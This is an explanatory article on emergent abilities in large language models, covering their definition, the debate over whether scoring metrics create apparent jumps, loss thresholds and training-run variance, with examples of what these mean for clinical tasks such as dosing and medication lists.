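# Emergent capabilities in large language models and their reliability for clinical tasks

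## What is an emergent ability?

An emergent ability is one that large language models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody would have expected from studying only the smaller ones. The idea comes from research on how language models change as they get larger. It matters for medicine because health tasks require several of the first abilities that researchers described as emergent, such as calculating, following instructions and reasoning in steps.

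### Language models and their scale

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. At each position, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Almost any task can be done this way if it is phrased as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a short explainer by two of the researchers who defined the term "emergent ability", uses translation as its example. The model receives an input, called a prompt, that reads "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", and completes the sentence. The meaning of "language model" has since broadened, and the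 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies the name to models that process images, computer code and commands to other software.

A model's parameters are its adjustable values. During training, a program runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so the largest GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³. "Scale"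 can mean parameters, training data or compute. The three have usually grown together, and people often quote only one.

This first and longest phase is pretraining. Developers measure its progress by the pretraining loss, which is the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. The penalty for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Loss falls regularly with scale, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to that fall. Its simplest form is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can train a few small models and forecast the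 loss of a large one quite well.

It is much less clear how a given loss translates into performance on a particular task. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives a small example in which GPT-3 models of different sizes had to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size, but the answers changed in stages. Tiny models gave the right name no noticeable probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only even larger ones got both right.

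Three techniques for improving a model's performance come up throughout the literature. In few-shot prompting, the user puts worked examples before the real question, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model's parameters don't change. The examples can make a large difference. On four-digit addition, Brown and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 answered 4.0% of questions correctly with no example, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with many. Instruction tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, after which it tends to follow new instructions. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can build on those steps.

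### Two parts of one definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", and most later work uses this definition. They added that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They described a graph of score against scale in which the curve stays flat, close to random guessing, until it reaches some critical scale, and then climbs well above chance. The score expected by chance depends on the test. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and practically nothing on an arithmetic problem whose answer must match exactly.

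Wei and colleagues' definition includes both sharpness and unpredictability, but a change can have one without the other. Water freezes sharply, but we can predict when from its temperature. A skill can improve gradually and still surprise everyone because nobody thought to test for it. Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), from which Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence, uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. Wei and colleagues instead reason that because small models lack an ability, extrapolation cannot predict it. This is true of extrapolating the scores alone, since a flat line at 25% extends to 25%, but a different quantity might still predict the ability. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that some researchers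 dispute the sudden jumps altogether and have devised other ways of scoring.

The idea of emergence in language models traces back to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay by a physicist. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that one could start from those laws and rebuild the world. He argued that the behaviour of large aggregates is not "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own concepts. His strongest example is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did.

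Wei and colleagues replaced the number of particles with model scale. They kept the failure of extrapolation and the phase transition, but their test for emergence leaves out the new concepts. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to this omission in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They call a system emergent when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a liquid through bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without following individual molecules. Their definition does not require an abrupt change, and under it a graph of test scores cannot establish emergence, however steep it is. One would have to look inside the network for a new organisation that explains the scores. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks the argument about scores is beside the point, but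 he concludes that the abilities are emergent in the full sense known from physics and biology, because they arise from the interaction of very many simple units and nobody can derive them from the units one by one.

Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) quotes a looser definition, under which a behaviour is emergent if it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Nearly everything a language model does would qualify by that standard. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found no consensus and observed that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested against the stricter, mechanistic standard.

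The narrow definition is the useful one for medicine, because claims that a medical skill has emerged are based on score curves. In this sense, "emergent" describes only the shape of a curve, not how the model arrives at its answers.

### The main examples

To find out how common emergence is, Wei and colleagues sorted by hand 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models. They labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed, because judging whether performance is "near-random" is partly subjective. They classified 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45 no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 were too noisy or irregular to classify. Emergent tasks were therefore common but not the majority, and the type of task was a poor predictor of emergence. Arithmetic, the best-known example, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

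The table lists the scales at which Wei and colleagues saw some of the main abilities appear. All the models date from 2020 to 2022, and newer ones have since replaced them. Google developed LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind developed Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
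| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefit from instruction tuning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Benefit from chain of thought, maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

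The arithmetic result shows that an ability can count as present even when the model gets most problems wrong. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exactly correct answers. The version with 13 billion parameters, where the table places the threshold, solved fewer than 10% of three-digit problems, while the full GPT-3 reached 80.2% on addition and 94.2% on subtraction. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating. Krakauer and colleagues place the jump later. They cite 1% at 6 billion parameters, an "only slightly" better 8% at 13 billion, and then a sudden rise to 80% at 175 billion. Whether the ability emerged at 13 or at 175 billion depends on whether emergence means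 the first rise above near-zero accuracy or the steepest rise.

MMLU (Massive Multi-task Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that a model needs a minimum size to have broad knowledge, at least if it cannot look things up. However, the Gopher family had no models between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla had none between 7 and 70 billion. With so few sizes to compare, even a gradual improvement would look sudden.

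The Word in Context test shows how hard emergent abilities are to predict, even for a model's developers. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 scored no better than chance, even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with a one-directional design and 540 billion parameters, so the change they proposed was not necessary.

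Wei and colleagues extended the term to techniques that fail to help, or do harm, until the model is large enough. Chain of thought overtook ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ FLOPs. Instruction tuning worsened models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and began to help at a similar scale, which the paper gives as 68 billion parameters in one place and rounds to 100 billion in another. At the time, someone who tried either method on a small model would have concluded that it did not work.

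### Why a threshold is not a fixed property

These thresholds depend on how scale is measured as well as on the ability. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as much text (1.34 trillion tokens against 325 billion), so the two used nearly the same compute. The two model families have the same MMLU threshold when scale is measured in compute, but very different thresholds when it is measured in parameters.

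Whether an ability emerges does not depend on compute alone either. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including reading comprehension from a graduate admissions test, logic grid puzzles and questions in Persian, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance. PaLM was also trained with less compute (2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs) than GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³) or LaMDA (5.5 × 10²³). Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because its training data was better, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and because its design differed, for instance in how it splits numbers into digits. Nobody has isolated the cause, because that would have required retraining a very expensive model many times.

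Once researchers know that an ability is possible, they also find ways to produce it in smaller models. Instruction tuning at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but it soon worked in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Another team added training on human feedback, and people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of much larger models. Smaller models can also do arithmetic. GPT-3 had first shown signs of three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, solved between 98.5% and 100% of simple addition problems. This comparison covers only parameter counts, and a small model's training can still have been long and expensive.

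A claim such as "this skill needs 60 billion parameters" applies only to the models, training data and prompts used at the time. Even if it was correct then, it may be of no use to a hospital two years later.

### Clinical tasks, capability and reliability

Hardly any of this early work concerned health. BIG-Bench included a task on suicide risk and one with medical questions in Russian, but Wei and colleagues could not classify either because the suicide risk task had too few examples and the evaluation of the Russian task was incomplete. Others soon proposed medical question answering as an emergent ability, but it is only one of many kinds of clinical task.

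Some clinical tasks produce a choice or a number. In diagnosis, the model proposes which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms and test results. In triage, it judges how soon the patient needs care, and where. To calculate a dose, it combines a rule from a reference work with the patient's weight, age or kidney function. To choose a test or treatment, it must also consider the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and often their wishes. Other tasks produce free text, such as summarising a long record, drafting a referral or discharge letter, extracting diagnoses from notes, explaining a result, or advising someone at home who describes a problem in their own words. A wrong dose is easy to recognise once somebody checks the calculation, but a summary that leaves out an allergy can still read well. Who reads the output also matters, because a doctor may notice an error that a worried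 parent would act on.

Each of these tasks raises questions of both capability and reliability. Capability is whether the model can do the task at all. Reliability is whether it does the task dependably when it is run again on the same case, when the wording changes, or when information is missing, and whether it signals that it may be wrong. Suppose a medicine's dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram and a child weighs 18 kilograms. A model that correctly answers 270 milligrams has the capability. But no one could safely leave the calculation to it if it multiplies 40 by 15 and answers 600 when a nurse enters about the same weight as 40 pounds, or if it assumes a weight instead of asking when a nurse leaves it out.

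The definition of emergence concerns only capability. It requires a score to rise clearly above guessing, so 45% on a four-option test would be enough. Wei and colleagues noted that an ability can emerge and then level off, and that further scale is not guaranteed to bring it to the level a user needs. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit addition, which was remarkable for a system trained only to predict text. At the same accuracy, a ward that calculates 100 doses a day would get about 20 wrong.

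## Does the scoring method create the jumps?

The evidence for emergent abilities consists of score curves, whose shape depends on the scoring method as well as on the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring method. In their view, the models had been improving steadily, but researchers scored them by methods that give almost no credit until an answer is perfect. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but thought this was at best part of the explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expressed the effect as a formula and tested its predictions.

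### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from a scaling law in which the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so that loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Any other smooth decline would also work. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the chance that the model gets the token right, so p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls. Suppose the correct answer is k tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the rest, its chance of scoring 1 is p^k.

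The same outputs look different under a score that counts mistakes, such as token edit distance. This is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For an answer of k tokens, each correct with probability p, the distance is about k(1 − p), so it shrinks in proportion to the error rate per token.

Suppose a model has to copy a patient's ten current medicines from the hospital record into a discharge letter, and the list counts as correct only if all ten items are right. Suppose also that each item is one unit with the same chance p of being right.

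| Chance that one item is right (p) | Penalty per item (−ln p) | Lists with all ten items right (p¹⁰) | Expected errors per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising the accuracy per medicine from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors from the average list, but still leaves only 11% of lists perfect. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors and raises the share of perfect lists by 49 percentage points. A plot of perfect lists alone would therefore seem to show models that cannot do the task followed by models that can, while a count of errors would show improvement from the start. The jump also depends on the length of the list. With two medicines instead of ten, the shares would rise more gradually, from 25% to 64%, 81%, 90% and 98%.

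The formula for perfect lists assumes that the items are independent and equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that independence does not hold for real models, and defend it only as an approximation that gives curves of roughly the right shape. In a medication list, mistakes probably cluster, since a model that overlooks the second page of a chart misses every medicine on it. Clustering raises the share of perfect lists for a given p. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every item right or every item wrong, p = 0.5 gives 50% perfect lists instead of 0.1%. Unequal difficulty lowers the share. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of nine items right and a 50% chance with one unusual drug name, the average chance is 94%. The formula then gives 54% perfect lists, but the true share is 46%. The expected number of errors can be calculated without either assumption, as long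 as p is the average over the items.

### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Many of the tasks on which researchers reported emergence were multiple-choice tests. Each answer is a single option rather than a long chain of tokens, so the argument has to rely on a cutoff in the scoring instead. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, whatever the margin. The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the options. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

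Suppose four models of increasing size answer a question with four possible diagnoses. They assign probabilities of 15%, 25%, 34% and 37% to the correct diagnosis and 45%, 39%, 36% and 33% to the most probable wrong one, and split the remainder equally between the other two. If a model gets 1 when its most probable diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise, their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 1.01, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.55. The grade changes only between the third and fourth models, where the probabilities change least.

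The scoring method explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats a pass mark as a threshold on a hidden continuous score, and shows that smooth progress in that score can turn into a sharp change in the pass rate. If hundreds of questions cross the threshold at very different scales, their average rises gradually even though each one flips abruptly. A sharp jump in the average requires many questions to cross at about the same scale, and the scoring method alone does not explain why they would.

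The Brier score can also follow training compute less closely than the log-probability of the correct answer does. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely several scores followed compute on each question, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Both the Brier score and multiple-choice grade require dividing by the total probability of the listed options, and after that step the correlation exceeded 0.75 on only about 40% of the questions. Converting the result into a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it into a grade weakened the correlation again.

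Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. With four options, a model that gives the right answer 0.4 is correct if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A Brier score can therefore remove the jump from a curve without making the curve predictable, and Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence involves both jumps and unpredictability.

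### Small tests and missing sizes

A strict score needs a large test to detect low success rates. With n questions, the smallest success rate above zero that a test can register is 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, about the rate of perfect medication lists at p = 0.5, has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of scoring zero on 100 questions, and its developers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether. With 1,000 questions the chance of a zero is still 37%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring it down to 5%. Some real tests were far smaller. A BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues classified as emergent, had 32 questions.

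The same arithmetic applies to rare failures, which matter more in a hospital than rare successes. A model that produces a dangerous dose once in 1,000 calculations will produce none in a test of 100 calculations about nine times in ten.

Asking the same question many times also improves the resolution. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each question until one was correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divided successes by attempts to get the success rate. Their models had only 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Most would have scored zero on ordinary tests, but repeated sampling revealed success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with model size. The largest model correctly named a film from a row of emojis in 0.26% of attempts, an ability Wei and colleagues had seen emerge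 only with PaLM, a much larger model. The method works only where guessing almost never succeeds. On a test with four options, the 25% success rate from guessing would hide such small differences.

Widely spaced model sizes can also make gradual improvement look sudden, as with Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered public access to four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. That gap weakens the evidence for a sudden jump, but four points are also very few for showing that a curve is smooth.

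### How the argument was tested

If the scoring method creates the jumps, the same answers should show a jump under one score but not another. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the GPT-3 family on products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, giving two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased, but token edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. After generating more test questions, they found that every model in the family scored above chance even by exact match. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

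"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results for most other model families, which were private at the time. It looked for emergence with a score that divides the difference between a family's best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five ever showed a possible emergent ability. In a list that Wei had labelled by hand, all the emergent cases fell under four metrics, and exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. That concentration is striking, but a metric used on most tasks would account for most of the emergent cases even if it did not create the jumps. Stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the other metrics.

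Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took LaMDA's outputs from BIG-Bench and found that jumps seen under multiple-choice grade disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score. They also pointed out that a few jumps could appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give close to 90,000 combinations to search.

In their last experiment, the researchers tried to produce sudden jumps in image models by changing the score. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such jumps in these models before. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Similarly, in networks that classified handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters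 rose gradually, but a jump appeared when a group of characters counted only if the network had classified all of them correctly. The experiment proves that a choice of metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that this is what happened in any particular language model.

Public statements of the claim sometimes went beyond the evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly leaves open whether language models can have such abilities.

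### Objections

Wei and colleagues had run a similar check in 2022, with mixed results. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks that seemed emergent in LaMDA. On all six, the loss improved at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, where the ordinary scores were still close to chance. This supports the central point of the mirage argument, since the small models were improving without it showing in their scores. But on the three tasks with free-form answers, the loss curve also bent at the scale where the score rose sharply, which would not happen under a smooth power law.

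They also scored three tasks with free-form answers using metrics that award partial credit, and the jump remained under all of them. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, and BLEURT uses a trained model to judge how similar the two are. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply that covers BLEU and ROUGE but not BLEURT. They point out that a metric can award partial credit without being linear. BLEU multiplies the results for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

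Berti and colleagues criticize the arithmetic experiment's use of edit distance, which measures how similar two strings of symbols look. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 has one wrong token and an edit distance of 1, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 999 instead of 1000 is off by only 1, but the two numbers share no digits, so the edit distance is 4. Smooth improvement in edit distance is therefore weak evidence that the models were gradually learning to add.

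Berti and colleagues also object to the graphs. The curves that show small models scoring above chance have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much room as a rise from 10% to 100%. On the longer sums, accuracy went from below 10% to nearly 100% between the second-largest model and the largest, which Berti and colleagues consider a jump. The logarithmic axis shows that the small models were already improving, while an ordinary axis shows when the ability became usable. Berti and colleagues also complain that the match between formula and data was judged only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

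They object to the BIG-Bench analysis's thresholds and size. They say it counted a case as emergent only if the emergence score was above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, though most people would still call that a jump. The comparison with the Brier score covered only three LaMDA tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, was not emergent under the original metric either. Their own counterexamples also need some care, because they list a periodic table task among the jumps that remain under partial credit, whereas Wei and colleagues' appendix puts it among the tasks that improve smoothly.

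In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responded to the point about missing model sizes by accepting that one extra parameter would hardly take a model from 50% to 90%, and that a curve with enough points might be smooth everywhere. But he argued that developers don't train models at sizes that close together, and that people can't predict the later rise from results that stay flat up to some size. He added that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could be used to predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence of this at the time.

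Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts most of the mathematics but still thinks that some sharp curves are real. He compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Many real tasks behave similarly because they require a series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest. Their success curves are steep for the same reason that p^k is, whichever metric a researcher chooses. It may also be impossible to divide such a task into simple parts before anyone has solved it, so nobody would know which p to track.

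By late 2026 the dispute had ended without a clear winner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since others also appear in continuous metrics.

### Which score suits a dose or a diagnosis?

Quanta Magazine illustrated the case for partial credit with the sum of 100 and 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. Wei used a similar example to argue against partial credit, saying that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and that giving some credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. Hu and colleagues agree that tests need better resolution, but they also reject changing the metric because it doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what users care about.

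Edit distance is the wrong score for a dose. The child in the earlier example needs 270 milligrams. An answer of 268 has two wrong digits but is less than 1% too low. An answer of 2700 has only one extra digit, so it gets a better edit distance, but it is a tenfold overdose. Relative error ranks the two answers correctly, but its average over many patients can improve while just as many children receive an unsafe dose. Each child needs a dose within a safe range, so the score should be pass or fail, with a tolerance based on pharmacology rather than on how many digits match. A pass-or-fail score can jump while the underlying errors shrink smoothly. The model would then be giving more safe doses, but the jump would be poor evidence that something new had formed inside it.

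The right score for a diagnosis depends on what the user sees. If an app shows someone at home a single condition, a correct diagnosis ranked second doesn't help them, so multiple-choice grade is the fair score. But a doctor might see a list of possible conditions with their probabilities. Suppose the patient has a blood clot in the lung. An older model gives this a probability of 5% and a newer one gives it 30%, though both rank pneumonia first. Both get a multiple-choice grade of 0, but the Brier score can reflect the difference, which matters because the higher probability might prompt the doctor to order a scan.

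The medication list falls between these cases. If a pharmacist corrects every list, the number of errors is a fair measure of the remaining work, and a fall from five errors to one greatly reduces that work even though 65% of the lists still contain a mistake. If nobody checks the lists, the share of perfect lists is closer to what the patient needs to know. A missing vitamin and a missing blood thinner count equally in both measures, so a clinical test would have to weight the items by the harm a mistake could cause.

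Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study on whether people's judgement of answers has a threshold. They recommend continuous metrics for forecasting how models will improve with scale, and a large test for anyone who prefers a strict metric. A hospital has reason to prefer a strict metric, and the lists it most needs to find are the rare ones with a dangerous mistake.

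## Which jumps survive better measurement, and can they be predicted?

Some reported jumps remain when performance is measured with continuous scores. Researchers have looked for what these jumps have in common and tried to predict them from models that do not yet have the ability.

### A threshold in the pretraining loss

Model size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pretraining loss. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve.

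On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar collection of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the maths word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically assigns a probability of about 11% to the actual next token (e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11).

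Du and colleagues scored saved copies of models on MMLU and C-Eval by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, where lower is better. On all three metrics, the models began to beat guessing at about the same loss, so the turn did not depend on the metric. The Brier score had been improving before that, but a model's Brier score can improve before it learns any answers. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, while one that puts 70% on one wrong option and 10% on each of the others scores 1.32. Moving from 1.32 to 0.75 means only that the model has stopped being confidently wrong. Although strict accuracy can hide gradual progress, a smooth Brier curve can also hide the point where a model starts to do better than guessing.

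Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, performance stays at 0 until the loss L falls below a threshold η, then rises as L falls further. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however many parameters are added, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss reaches η when N = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α), so a plot against model size also shows a flat line followed by a rise. More training text lowers L∞ and lets a smaller model reach the same threshold, which explains why thresholds measured in parameters differ so much between model families.

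Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exam collections. They scored GSM8K by exact match, so its jump could still come from the scoring. The value of 2.2 applies only to their models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens. Readers therefore can't use the published loss of another company's model to tell what it can do.

### Differences between training runs

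A number called the random seed determines a model's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training text. Training a large model is so expensive that a published scaling curve usually shows one run per size, and readers can't tell whether a second run would have given the same result.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

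Suppose that successful training runs score 80% and failed ones score 0%, and that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score then rises fairly steadily, from 8% to 24%, 48% and 72%. But for a developer who trains one model per size, the most likely sequence of scores is 0%, 0%, 80%, 80%. The jump is real in the sense that each model either has the ability or lacks it, but with different random seeds it could have come one size earlier or later.

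Size still mattered in these experiments. Hardly any runs succeeded until the models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer (explained below). That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so anyone relying on a single series of runs would have overestimated how large a model needs to be.

Zhao and colleagues could not train a large language model 80 times, so they imitated separate runs. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two small Qwen2.5 models with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into one cluster scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or above. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better. The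 split among the smaller models also appeared in the loss on the answers, a continuous metric, so a scoring cutoff did not create it. The general training loss did not split this way, which suggests that a loss curve can fail to show differences between runs that matter for a particular ability.

A score near 0% on a test with four options is much worse than guessing, so the model was not producing a valid option at all, and the successful copies had mainly learned the answer format. The MMLU threshold found by Du and colleagues could partly have the same cause. But their reading comprehension test used a similar format and showed no threshold, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that the exam questions are harder.

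It is unclear how much the random seed matters in full-scale training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages in different runs, though some runs differed substantially.

### What changes inside the model

Most language models contain attention heads, which calculate how much information each token should take from each earlier token. These weights form the head's attention pattern, which is sparse if only a few of the earlier tokens matter. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) linked the sudden appearance of simple abilities to changes in attention patterns.

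The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model saw a sequence, then saw it again without the last item, and had to supply that item. The other tasks were to repeat a word from earlier in the text, to continue a numbered list, and to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

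In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, at most 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step training run. The rise happened at a different step for each random seed, and in some of the smallest models it never happened. On the sequence task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models generally succeeded earlier.

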